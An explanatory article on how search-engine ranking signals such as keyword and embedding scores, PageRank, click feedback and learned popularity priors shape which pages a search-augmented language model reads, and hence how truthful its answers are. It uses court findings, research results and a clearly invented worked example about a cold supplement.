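# How retrieval ranking choices shape the truthfulness of search-augmented language models

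## From a question to an answer: where ranking comes in

A search-augmented language model searches the web, or a document collection, and writes its answer from what it finds. ChatGPT with web search, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity work this way, as do Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown above its ordinary search results. Google says AI Overviews reach more than 2 billion people (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026).

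A language model without search predicts the next fragment of text from patterns in its training data. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) listed the weaknesses of this method when it ruled on remedies in the government's antitrust case against Google. The model has no information newer than its training data, it handles common facts better than obscure ones, and it sometimes produces plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. Adding search, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation or grounding, helps with all three. The court found that it makes answers more accurate and more current, though some hallucination remains.

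Search augmentation makes a language model's answer depend on a search engine. The model reads a handful of pages out of hundreds of billions, and the search engine's ranking determines which ones. If the ranking favours popular pages, popular subjects or popular answers, the model's answers may inherit their flaws.

### Writing the query and finding candidates

Many systems let the model decide whether to search, and ranking has no influence on answers written without a search. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini ran a web search for 50.3% of 380 requests and Google's gemini-3.5-flash for 88.2%. Perplexity's Sonar searched every time because it has no mode without search. When gpt-5.4-mini didn't search, its answers still averaged over 1,300 characters.

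A model that can search usually writes its own queries. Google calls its version "query fan-out" and, in its explanation for website owners, gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model runs several related searches at once, including "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The wording already affects the results, since those two searches will return rather different pages.

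The queries go to a retriever, which scores documents against a query and returns the highest-scoring ones. It works from an index, a stored record of pages that the search company's software has visited. The court found that even at this stage, Google uses signals of a page's quality and popularity (how much attention it already gets) to decide how often to revisit it. A page that never entered the index will probably never appear in an answer.

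Keyword retrieval compares the words in a query with the words on a page. The standard formula, BM25, gives a page points for each query word it contains. A rare word such as "rhinitis" adds more points than a common one such as "cold", and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. Long pages get lower scores because they contain more words of every kind. The method is fast and good at finding exact names and numbers, but it is bad at synonyms. A page that uses only the term "acute viral rhinitis" gets no points for the query "common cold". Google's traditional ranking was in the style of BM25, according to notes that became a trial exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025).

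Embedding retrieval is meant to compare texts by meaning. A neural network turns the query and every page into lists of numbers, called embeddings. It is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. The retriever then computes the dot product of the query's list and each page's list by multiplying them position by position and adding up the products. Suppose the lists had only two numbers. A query at (0.6, 0.8) and a page at (0.8, 0.6) have a dot product of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, a close match, while a page at (0.8, −0.6) gets 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. Google's RankEmbed works on this principle. According to the notes of the Nayak call, it is extremely fast and strong on common queries but sometimes poor on rare ones. Many systems run keyword and embedding retrieval side by side and merge the results. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring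 Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) lists this as hybrid retrieval.

### Scoring, reranking and the cutoff

A commercial engine adds other signals to the match between query and page. Zhong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts*, a paper by engineers at the Chinese search company Baidu and academic co-authors, write the score for ordinary web search as a function of four quantities:

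score = Φ(relevance, authority, freshness, quality)

Authority here depends only on the type of site (government, company, individual). Freshness compares the publication date with how recent the results should be for the query, and quality means clear organisation and readable presentation. The weights on the ranking criteria vary with the query, but none of the criteria involves checking whether the page's claims are correct.

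Google uses over 100 raw signals, according to the Nayak notes, and combines them into a smaller set of top-level signals, each a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals. Because of the logarithm, for a raw signal that counts clicks, going from 10 clicks to 20 would add as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One signal, Navboost, records how often users click on a given page for a given query over 13 months. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia counted quality and popularity among the top-level signals. Two exhibits suggested to the court that popularity draws on visits made in the Chrome browser and on the number of links between pages.

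Commercial search engines do not publish their ranking weights, so the public does not know how much popularity counts in the final score. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists factors such as the words of the query, the expertise of sources and the user's location, and states that their weight depends on the query, but it gives no figures. The public copy of the Nayak notes is partly redacted. The court declined to make Google share its popularity and quality measures with competitors. For popularity, the reason was that the plaintiffs had not shown how much the measure relies on user data. Some researchers therefore audit live products by sending them questions and recording the responses. Others build their own pipeline and change one part at a time. This isolates causes better but gives weaker evidence about what Google or OpenAI does.

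After the first scoring, many systems run a second pass called reranking. An embedding retriever processes the query and the page separately, so it can prepare all the pages in advance. A cross-encoder, the usual kind of reranker, processes the query and a passage together and scores the pair. That takes much longer, so the system applies it only to a shortlist. *SAGEO Arena* (2026), a research replica of a generative search engine, splits documents into passages, picks a shortlist by keyword retrieval, reorders it with a cross-encoder and passes the top passages to the language model.

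The system then applies a cutoff, which limits how many of the top-ranked documents the model receives. Apple executive Eddy Cue described to the court a model that reads the first 10 hits. FastSearch, the Google service that supplies web results to the Gemini models, returns fewer documents than full Google Search, more quickly and at lower quality. Zhong and colleagues define the limit as a total amount of text. A person who distrusts the first page of results can turn to the second, but with a cutoff of 10, the page ranked eleventh has no effect on the model's answer unless another query brings it up.

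### Reading, writing and citing

The model may receive a snippet of a sentence or two from each page, a few passages, or the whole text. The Baidu system chooses whether to keep a page in full, keep parts of it, or discard it. A short extract saves space but can omit a qualification that appears further down the page.

The model then writes an answer from the question and the retrieved text. A Microsoft witness told the court that AI products treat search results as fact, so the quality of the results directly affects the quality of the answer. Zhong and colleagues point out that users of AI search mostly see the finished answer and seldom inspect the pages behind it, which makes an unreliable source harder to notice than in a list of links.

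Citation is the last step, and models cite only some of the results the search returned. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the share of search results cited in real use ranged from 1.7% to 34.0% across platforms. At most about 5% of the cited addresses came from the model's memory instead of the search results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports average citations per answer of 14.7 for ChatGPT, 8.4 for Copilot, 7.9 for Perplexity and 7.3 for Gemini.

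*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) found that pages ChatGPT retrieved more often over repeated runs were more likely to be cited. But outsiders rarely see all the candidate pages. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) compared 604 addresses that ChatGPT credited with the 1,481 in the search results that the service exposed, and found only 5 addresses in both sets. ChatGPT had evidently chosen its citations from a different list. So when a good page is missing from an answer, an auditor looking at citations often cannot tell whether the ranking left it out or the model passed over it.

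### Relevance, popularity, credibility, groundedness and truth

Relevance is how well a document matches the query, whether or not its content is true. Zhong and colleagues give the example of the query "What is Donnie Yen's actual height?" and a page whose writer feels that the actor is under 169 cm tall. The page is highly relevant, although the height it gives is a guess.

Popularity can belong to a page, a site, a subject or an answer. One measure of a page's popularity is how many other pages link to it. A rumour repeated on 10,000 obscure pages is a popular answer, even though none of those pages is popular.

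Source credibility is how accurate we can expect a source to be, based on its record, its standards or expert ratings. A national weather service is a credible source on tomorrow's rain, even though its forecasts are sometimes wrong.

Groundedness is whether the cited source supports what the answer says. It differs from "grounding", the technique of supplying sources, which does not guarantee that the answer follows them. One AI Overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while the pages it cited described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Xu and colleagues, who report the case, split thousands of AI Overviews into 98,020 single claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them. They also found that groundedness was largely independent of source quality, so an engine could cite better pages and still misreport them.

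Truthfulness is whether what the answer says is true, and a well-grounded answer can still be false. Zhong and colleagues describe a search in August 2026 for the spokesperson of Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain. One two-week-old page named the skier Eileen Gu, repeating a 2021 announcement that no longer applied. An answer that named Gu and cited this page would have been fully grounded but false.

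A search engine's signal for "quality" or "trustworthiness" may partly measure popularity. PageRank, Google's early method of rating a page by the number and importance of the links to it, feeds into what Google calls quality. The Baidu system considers audience size and engagement when it checks whether an individual publisher is reliable.

### The argument against popular rankings

With these terms, the worry about popularity can take the form of an argument in five steps.

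1. Rankings favour what is popular.
2. Popularity does not reliably track truth.
3. So skewed or low-credibility pages reach the model.
4. The model gives those pages weight.
5. So its answers become less true.

Each step is a matter of degree and open to doubt. Engines also use signals that counteract popularity, such as spam scores, and these might keep out most of the bad popular pages. Popularity might be weakly correlated with truth, so that ranking by it would still be better than picking pages at random and harmful only compared with a better method. A model might have learned in training to discount a shop's claims about its own products, or it might answer from its training and ignore the retrieved pages.

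"Less true" here means less true than the answer the same model would have given from a different selection of pages. Whether search makes answers truer than those of a model that cannot search is a separate question, and the answer could be yes even if every step of the argument holds.

### An invented example: five pages about supplement X

Suppose a user asks, "Does supplement X shorten a cold?" The true answer is no. The index holds five pages on the subject, each with three made-up scores between 0 and 1. Similarity is the score an embedding retriever assigns, popularity stands for links and visits, and reliability is the rating a panel of experts might give the source.

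| Page | Similarity to the query | Popularity | Reliability | Answer on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a health blog | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.5 | yes |
| B, a near-copy of A | 0.88 | 0.7 | 0.5 | yes |
| C, a shop | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.4 | yes |
| D, a medical review | 0.80 | 0.5 | 1.0 | no |
| E, a health agency | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.95 | no |

Ranking by similarity alone puts the pages in the order A, B, C, D, E. The blog probably ranks above the medical review because its headline repeats the user's question almost word for word, while the review uses terms like "supplementation" and "acute viral rhinitis". With a cutoff of three, the model receives only A, B and C, which all give the false answer. It can then write that supplement X shortens a cold, cite all three pages, and be faithful to each of them. Page D misses the cutoff by 0.05. With a cutoff of four, the model would have had one good source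 and three bad ones, one of which is a copy of another.

The ranking excluded both reliable pages on similarity alone. Popularity played no part, although the three selected pages are well visited. A false answer from a search-augmented model is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that popularity caused the error. Showing that it did would require changing the weight the ranking gives to popularity and checking whether different pages are selected.

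## Does popularity track truth? Links, clicks and feedback

The simplest way to add popularity to the supplement example is to multiply each page's similarity score by its popularity score. This changes the order from A, B, C, D, E to A, C, B, E, D.

| Page | Similarity × popularity | Answer on the page |
|---|---|---|
| A, a health blog | 0.81 | yes |
| C, a shop | 0.68 | yes |
| B, a near-copy of A | 0.62 | yes |
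| E, a health agency | 0.53 | no |
| D, a medical review | 0.40 | no |

With a cutoff of three, the model still receives A, B and C, which all give the false answer. With a cutoff of four, it would receive the health agency's page instead of the medical review, and both are correct. Popularity makes the answer neither better nor worse here, but that depends on the invented numbers. If the agency's popularity were 0.85 instead of 0.7, its page would score 0.64 and displace the blog's copy. Ranking by popularity helps if accurate pages attract more links and visits than inaccurate ones, which depends on why people link and click.

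### PageRank and the link as a vote

Early search engines relied on matching words and returned a lot of junk. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper that introduced Google, mention a major engine that answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page containing only a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks". Their remedy was PageRank, which scores a page by the links that point to it:

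PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

PR(A) is the PageRank of page A, and T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A. C(T₁) is the number of links out of T₁, so a page with many links passes on less through each one. The damping factor d is a number between 0 and 1, usually 0.85. Since each page's score depends on the scores of other pages, the computer starts with a guess for every page and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

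A single link from an important page can count for more than many links from obscure ones. Suppose the only link to page A comes from a page with a PageRank of 10 and two outgoing links. A's PageRank is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 10/2 = 4.4. If A instead had links from ten pages, each with a PageRank of 1 and 20 outgoing links, its PageRank would be 0.15 + 0.85 × 10 × 1/20 = 0.575.

Brin and Page also describe PageRank as a model of a "random surfer", who at each step either follows a link, with probability d, or gets bored and jumps to a random page, with probability 1 − d. Dividing a page's PageRank by the number of pages on the web gives the probability that the surfer is on that page. PageRank therefore measures popularity, and the calculation does not use the page's content.

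We might expect more from link counts because links resemble academic citations. Someone who adds a link has usually looked at the page and found it worth a visit. Brin and Page note that Yahoo's homepage, for example, would probably not link to a broken or low-quality page. Many such judgements together might be more reliable than any one of them.

A theorem about voting makes this idea precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces it to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group choosing between two answers by majority vote. If the voters decide independently and each is more likely right than wrong, a larger group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a group of three is right 65% of the time and a group of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only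 40% of the time, the group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

*Linking as voting*, a paper in the journal *Scientometrics*, proves similar theorems for links. As the number of pages grows, ranking by links tracks importance, provided that the people who add links do so independently and with minimal competence. However, a false page, such as a famous hoax, may still be important enough to link to. It is also doubtful that people link independently, because they can only link to pages they have found, and they find many of them through search engines that already favour pages with links.

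### Comparing PageRank with accuracy

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), a paper by researchers at Google, compared websites' accuracy with their PageRank, a measure of popularity based on links. Software extracted simple factual claims, such as a person's place of birth, from more than 2 billion web pages. A statistical model estimated how likely each claim was to be true and how accurate each website was, allowing for extraction mistakes. Across 2,000 randomly chosen websites, PageRank and estimated accuracy were almost unrelated.

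The researchers also looked at sites where estimated accuracy and PageRank disagreed. They took 100 sites with an estimated accuracy above 0.9, checked ten facts from each by hand, and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of these 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 celebrity gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, and all of them were in the bottom half for estimated accuracy.

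The gossip sites came from a list of the most popular ones, so their high PageRank is no surprise. The random sample is better evidence, but the accuracy scores cover facts that fit neatly into a database, not claims such as whether a supplement works. The sample also mixes sites on every subject, while a search engine chooses between pages that match the same query. Links and accuracy could be more or less closely related among those pages.

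Popularity may track truth more closely for some health subjects. *Can Consumers Trust Web-Based Information About Celiac Disease?* reports that nonprofit sites (including government sites and patient support groups) had a significantly higher median PageRank than commercial ones, possibly because people who run other websites consider them more reliable and link to them more often. This compares types of site, though, and a nonprofit site can still be wrong.

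Links also take time to accumulate. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues write that popularity is only very weakly correlated with quality for new pages, which few people have visited yet. They argue for adding some randomness to rankings so that new pages get a chance to be seen. In *Ranking nodes in growing networks*, Mariani, Medo and Zhang (2015) simulated growing networks and found that PageRank often failed to identify the most valuable nodes. This matters for truth when facts change, because a page that was right when people linked to it keeps its links after it goes out of date, while the page with the correction starts with none.

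### Rank brings clicks, and clicks raise rank

Old pages may have another advantage. If a search engine puts popular pages at the top, more people see and click on them, and some link to them. The extra clicks and links then keep the pages at the top.

Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, looked for this pattern on 154 websites. They downloaded the sites twice, seven months apart, and compared how many links pointed to each of 7.8 million pages that appeared in both snapshots. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start gained more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none.

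These figures can't show that search engines caused the gap, because popular pages might attract more links even if nobody used a search engine. Cho and Roy therefore compared two mathematical models. In one, people discover pages only by following links, and visits to a page are proportional to its popularity P. In the other, they discover pages only through a search engine. Click records from the search engine AltaVista suggested that clicks on a result were proportional to R^(−3/2), where R is its position in the list. The tenth result would then get about a thirtieth as many clicks as the first. A snapshot of the web suggested that a page's position was in turn proportional to P^(−3/2). Putting the second relation into the first gives:

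visits ∝ (P^(−3/2))^(−3/2) = P^(9/4)

If one page is nine times as popular as another, it gets nine times as many visits when people follow links and about 140 times as many when they search. Cho and Roy calculated that a very good but unknown page would take 66 times as long to become popular when people search as when they follow links.

The model assumes a single search engine that always returns the same list. Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, thought this assumption was the mistake. For 28,164 web pages, they gathered link counts from Yahoo and traffic figures from Alexa, which recorded the browsing of people who had installed its toolbar. If people only followed links, ten times as many links should bring ten times as much traffic. If they only used search, the models predicted between 63 and 178 times as much.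 Over part of the range, ten times as many links actually brought about six times as much traffic.

Fortunato and colleagues attribute this to people searching for specific things. Most queries match only a tiny part of the web, so a page with few links can still come first for a narrow query. When they added this effect to the model, it reproduced the traffic data closely. They acknowledge other possible explanations, and toolbar users may not be typical. Still, their data are hard to reconcile with the idea that search engines send nearly all traffic to a few famous sites.

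The two findings are compatible if popular pages become entrenched among the results for a single query. Narrow queries help obscure pages on obscure subjects, but among the pages about supplement X, the one with the most links can still come first every time. Neither paper measured whether the popular pages were accurate. Cho and Roy define a page's quality as the probability that a visitor will like it, so a false page that people like would count as high quality.

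### A model with true and false websites

*Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (Germano and Sobbrio, 2018) models the feedback loop. In the model, people search for the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to vaccinate a child. Each of M websites gives one answer and never changes it. A site is right with probability q, which is above one half.

N people search one after another, and each clicks on one site. Each person starts with a hunch that is right with probability p, where p is above one half. On average, the websites are more accurate than the hunches. Each person also has a belief about which answer most sites give, and that belief is correct with probability μ.

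A site's appeal to a person goes up by γ if it agrees with the person's hunch, and by 1 − γ if it gives what the person thinks is the majority answer. So γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much people prefer to read what they already believe. Germano and Sobbrio divide the appeal by the number of sites that give the same answer, since otherwise an answer would gain just by having more copies. The probability that a person clicks on site m is then:

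ρ(m) = r(m) × v(m) / (the sum of r × v over all sites)

Here v(m) is the site's appeal and r(m) is its ranking score, which is higher for sites nearer the top. After each click, the search engine updates the score:

new r(m) = ν × old r(m) + (1 − ν) × ρ(m)

The number ν, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the ranking changes. People in the model notice high-ranked sites more, but they don't take a high rank as a sign that a site is right.

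Germano and Sobbrio call their main result the "advantage of the fewer". All else equal, a group of sites that give the same answer can attract more clicks in total if there are fewer of them, as long as the group doesn't switch between minority and majority.

Suppose 20 sites are right and one is wrong, and everyone knows what most sites say (μ = 1). The 55% of people with a correct hunch (p = 0.55) click only on correct sites. The other 45% have a hunch that conflicts with the majority answer. If the results were in random order, these people would choose the false site a third of the time (γ = 0.33), which is 15% of all clicks. Those clicks all go to one site, while the other 85% are split among 20, so the false site rises in the ranking. It then gets more clicks from people with the wrong hunch because of its higher position. In the long run, it ranks first and gets 39% of all clicks.

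The same equations give a very different result when there are more false sites:

| False sites among the 21 | Their total share of clicks, ranked by popularity | Their total share, random order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 15% |
| 2 | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | 17% | 15% |
| 4 | 0% | 15% |

Four false sites split the clicks of people with a wrong hunch, so none gets enough to compete. They fall in the ranking until even those people click on correct sites. In this case, popularity ranking combines what many people know and gives a better result than random order. The advantage of the fewer can also favour the truth, because a lone correct site among many false ones would get the same boost.

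Germano and Sobbrio also averaged over all the ways the sites could be right or wrong. On average, popularity ranking does at least as well as random order if people care little about confirming their hunches and are good at telling what most sites say. If they care more about confirmation, this holds only if the websites are not too accurate, because when websites are very accurate, the few false ones gain most from being few. Personalised rankings weaken the feedback between groups of people, so they tend to do harm where that feedback is good and help where it is bad.

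The comparison with random order doesn't show whether adding popularity to a good relevance score makes the top results more accurate. Luck can also affect rankings. In the basic model, the starting order makes no difference in the long run, but if people favour high positions strongly enough, a site with an early lead over an otherwise identical one keeps increasing that lead.

### An experiment with cats and dogs

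In *The Few-get-richer*, Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019) tested the mechanism on 786 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants first said whether they were a cat person, a dog person or neither. They then chose one button from a vertical list of 20, each leading to a photo of a cat or a dog. Only three or four buttons were visible without scrolling, and the dog photos started at the bottom.

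The researchers divided the participants into eight groups of about 100. In four groups, the list put the photos with the most clicks at the top. In the other four, the order never changed. The number of dog photos among the 20 also varied, and the rest were cat photos.

| Dog photos in the list | Share of clicks on dogs, ordered by popularity | Share of clicks on dogs, fixed order |
|---|---|---|
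| 17 | 53% | 44% |
| 12 | 69% | 37% |
| 8 | 76% | 40% |
| 3 | 71% | 27% |

Three dog photos attracted a larger share of clicks than 17 did when popularity set the order, but a smaller share when the order was fixed. Contrary to the prediction, eight photos attracted a slightly larger share than three, but the group with eight happened to contain more dog people (65% against 55%). In simulations with the same mix of people in every group, the share rose steadily from 47% with 17 dog photos to 75% with three.

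Each group went through the process only once, and early clicks influenced later ones, so a repeat could give rather different percentages. Dog people (55%) also outnumbered cat people (30%), which helped the dog photos. In the simulations, though, the effect persisted even when seven times as many users preferred the more numerous kind of item. The experiment shows that the feedback loop can favour a small group of items, but not how often this favours falsehood, since there is no correct choice between a cat and a dog.

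Germano and colleagues conclude that removing some false websites from search results could increase the total traffic to those that remain if many users look for such sites. They suggest that search engines account for the number of items of each kind when counting clicks.

### When popularity is evidence of truth

Popularity is evidence of truth if true pages become popular more often than false ones. Suppose 30% of true pages become popular and 20% of false ones do. If a page has even odds of being true, learning that it is popular raises the probability to 60%. If the two rates are equal, popularity is not evidence either way, and if false pages become popular more often, popularity is evidence that a page is false.

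Accurate pages will attract links at a higher rate than inaccurate ones when people can check a claim and link to the page because it passed. A programmer who links to a fix after trying it provides good evidence that it works. But someone who takes supplement X for a cold and recovers has learned almost nothing about whether it helped, because colds go away on their own. Even a million visits and links from such people would be weak evidence that it works. If most of them start out with the same mistaken belief, the jury theorem implies that a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong.

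Clicks are probably weaker evidence of truth than links. People click before they read the page, so a click mostly reflects the title, the snippet and the position in the list. A link usually comes from someone who has seen the page, although people also link to pages to mock or refute them. Germano and Sobbrio cite a 2013 finding that the top search results for yes-or-no medical questions gave the correct answer less than half the time. A high rank was therefore poor evidence of a correct answer on the kind of question in the supplement example, though the finding doesn't isolate popularity as the cause.

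### When the reader is a language model

Human clicks still help shape the rankings that language models depend on, for example through Google's Navboost signal. But a language model doesn't use a list of results the way a person does, so some of Germano and Sobbrio's assumptions may not hold.

In their model, each person reads one page, so the harm done by false sites depends on the share of clicks those sites get. A language model reads every page above the cutoff. If there are 21 sites with one false site at the top, a language model with a cutoff of ten would read nine correct pages and one false one, which seems less worrying than the 39% of people's clicks that the false site gets. With three false sites, however, the false sites hold the top three places, each with about 5.6% of clicks, compared with about 4.6% for each correct site. A language model with a cutoff of three would then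 read only false pages, even though people give those sites only 17% of their clicks. On a subject with few pages, it might not take many false ones to produce this result.

The people in the model also have independent hunches, so their mistakes partly cancel out. Copies of the same language model have the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If a search engine counted the pages that a language model opens as clicks, a million searches might carry little more information than one. Users who read the answer without opening any pages would add no clicks, so the ranking would lose human judgements, good and bad.

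Germano and Sobbrio assume that people learn nothing from the ranking itself. They note that more sophisticated people, who could watch the ranking change over time, might well work out the truth. A language model usually gets a single list, with no record of how each page reached its place. It might treat a high position as a sign of reliability, or ignore the order and judge only the text.

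## Popularity inside learned retrievers: familiar subjects and expected answers

A search system that uses no links or clicks can still favour what is popular. Embedding retrievers learn from large amounts of text, in which some people, places and claims come up far more often than others. A company's search tool for its own documents may therefore favour familiar subjects and answers, even with no data on links or visits.

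### How a retriever learns to score

An embedding retriever's score is the dot product of two embeddings. The score has no term for popularity, so any preference for it must come from the embeddings, which depend on training.

Training usually has two stages. Engineers start with a language model that has learned from general text, then train it further on questions paired with passages that answer them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, give the usual objective, which is to raise the right passage's share of this total:

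share = e^s(q, p⁺) / [e^s(q, p⁺) + e^s(q, p₁) + … + e^s(q, pₘ)]

Here s(q, p) is the dot product for question q and passage p. The right passage is p⁺, and p₁ to pₘ are wrong ones. If the right passage scores 2 and two wrong ones score 1 and 0, its share is 0.67. If training raises the right passage's score to 3, its share becomes 0.84.

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, point out that this objective rewards any feature that separates right passages from wrong ones, including features unrelated to the question. If most of the right passages in the training pairs are about famous people, the network can lower its error by scoring such passages higher whatever the question. So the network can learn a popularity bias from both the general text, where common names and answers appear many times, and the training pairs.

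### Common and rare subjects

In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021), Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues built a test called EntityQuestions from 24 kinds of fact in the database Wikidata. A typical question is "Where was Arve Furset born?" They compared BM25, the standard keyword formula, with DPR, an early embedding retriever trained on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches. For each retriever, they measured the share of questions for which the top 20 passages contained the answer.

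| Questions | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| EntityQuestions, place of birth | 25.4% | 75.3% |

The researchers then grouped subjects by popularity, measured by how many links within Wikipedia point to them. DPR did well on the most popular subjects but quickly got worse on less popular ones. BM25 was less sensitive to popularity, which makes sense because its formula gives more weight to rare words, so an unusual name helps.

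Rarity was only part of the problem, because extra training on birthplace questions raised DPR's accuracy on them from 25.4% to 73.9%, even though the training did not include the names in the test. But its accuracy on Natural Questions dropped by more than 17 percentage points.

Retrievers have improved a lot since then. Zhang and colleagues tested newer ones on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects that vary widely in popularity. This time the figures are for the top 10 passages.

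| Retriever | Rare subjects | In between | Common subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| Contriever with RPDR training | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |

NV-Embed, a much larger model than Contriever, gained about 10 points on common subjects and fewer than 3 on rare ones. But on EntityQuestions, three newer retrievers found answers about rare subjects roughly as often as BM25 (45% to 49%, against 48%). The advantage on common subjects appears in both tests, but the disadvantage on rare ones seems to depend on the questions.

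The last row shows Contriever after Zhang and colleagues trained it on generated questions about rare subjects. They kept only the questions that a second network could reconstruct from their embeddings, because they expected these to be easier to learn. Even a random selection of the generated questions raised accuracy on rare subjects from 52.3% to 66.8%, so most of the gain came from practice with rare subjects rather than from the filtering. The retriever still had trouble with unusual spellings, and the researchers suggest sending such questions to BM25.

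When a retriever fails to find a page about an obscure footballer, the model may answer wrongly from memory, since language models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones. The failed search doesn't itself give the model a false claim. With GPT-3.5 writing the answers, the improved retriever raised accuracy by 11.7% over Contriever.

### Searching by the expected answer

A retriever might also favour a popular answer, whatever the subject of the question. Because the retriever is built on a language model, its vector for a question may already partly encode a likely answer, which would raise the scores of passages that mention that answer. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested this on eight retrievers, with 1,000 facts for each.

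One of their questions asks for the citizenship of Mukul Roy. The expected answer is India, and the researchers picked Bulgaria as the alternative. They first measured how strongly the underlying language model leaned towards the expected answer:

x = log p(India) − log p(Bulgaria)

If the model gave India a probability of 40% and Bulgaria 1%, x would be about 3.7. They kept only facts with x above zero and made two comparisons. In the first, the retriever scored two sentences that differed only in whether they gave Roy's citizenship as India or Bulgaria. In the second, it scored the sentence about Bulgarian citizenship against "Mukul Roy died in India", which contains the expected answer but doesn't address the question.

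| Retriever | Expected answer wins, sentences otherwise identical | Expected answer wins in a sentence about something else |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 50% | 0% |
| DPR | 62.5% | 36.6% |
| Contriever | 72.3% | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 94.6% | 65.0% |

The other three retrievers, all versions of a model called Spider, fall between DPR and E5-large in both columns. The more strongly the language model leaned towards the expected answer, the larger the advantage for the sentence containing it. The correlations were moderate, from 0.21 to 0.52 in the first comparison and from 0.13 to 0.30 in the second.

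The first comparison doesn't show that the bias makes results less true. India is the recorded answer and Bulgaria is a made-up one, so a retriever that prefers India ranks the true answer higher. The second comparison is more worrying, but part of the effect may be confusion between similar statements. When the question asked who manufactures a product, retrievers preferred the off-topic sentence between 64% and 100% of the time, perhaps because companies often own what they make. For diplomatic relations between countries, they almost never did. The passages were also all single sentences written from templates, and real pages contain much more for a retriever to match.

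Avigad and colleagues therefore added a test with ordinary passages and questions that have several correct answers. Every retriever ranked evidence for the answer that its language model rated as likely higher than evidence for other correct answers. Because those other answers are also true, accuracy can't justify the preference, although well-known answers may have more passages written about them. A user who asks how to treat an illness might get mostly pages about the most familiar treatment.

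The direction of the bias depends on what the language model learned. If most of the training text supported the claim that supplement X shortens colds, even a small preference for the expected answer would push the medical review, which narrowly missed the top three, further down. If most of the text contradicted the claim, the same preference could bring it into the top three.

When facts have changed, the expected answer may be out of date. Avigad and colleagues argue that retrievers would then bring up stale pages, but they didn't test this. There is evidence for parts of their argument. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports that four language models still preferred the older answer at rates from 4.1% to 10.3% on facts for which they could produce the newer one when the prompt included a time cue. A retriever built on such a model might inherit the preference. In *When Retrieval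 Is Not Enough* (2026), two Qwen models answered questions from retrieved statements. Replacing an unrelated statement with an obsolete version of the correct one made both models less accurate, and in every new error the model gave the old value. The study retrieved statements by keyword, so it shows how a stale passage can affect a model's answers but not how often embedding retrievers fetch one.

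### Preferences that don't depend on the query

Some passages may have an advantage whatever the question is. A little arithmetic shows how a dot product allows this. Call the average of all query vectors m, and write a particular query as m + r, where r is what makes it different from the average. The score of passage p is then:

(m + r) · p = m · p + r · p

A passage's first term is the same for every query, so a high first term raises its score on all of them. Suppose m is (0.6, 0.2) and the query is (0.6, 0.8), so r is (0, 0.6). A passage at (0.9, 0.3) scores 0.60 + 0.18 = 0.78, and a passage at (0.3, 0.7) scores 0.32 + 0.42 = 0.74. The second passage matches the specific part of the query much better but still ranks lower.

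Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, call a learned preference of this kind a relevance prior. They first created one by putting the mark "[X]" at the start of 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and 10% of the others, then training two small retrievers on it. In the test, where the mark was unrelated to relevance, the retrievers were worse at finding relevant documents without it. Neither BM25 nor retrievers trained on a balanced set showed this effect.

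They then looked for natural priors in three leading retrievers. They used a simple classifier to predict, from a document's embedding alone, whether human annotators had marked the document as relevant to some query. It did better than chance on most collections, but only barely on one of medical texts and one of scientific claims. Classifiers built on different retrievers gave similar scores to the same documents (correlations of 0.49 to 0.69), probably because the retrievers share much of their training data.

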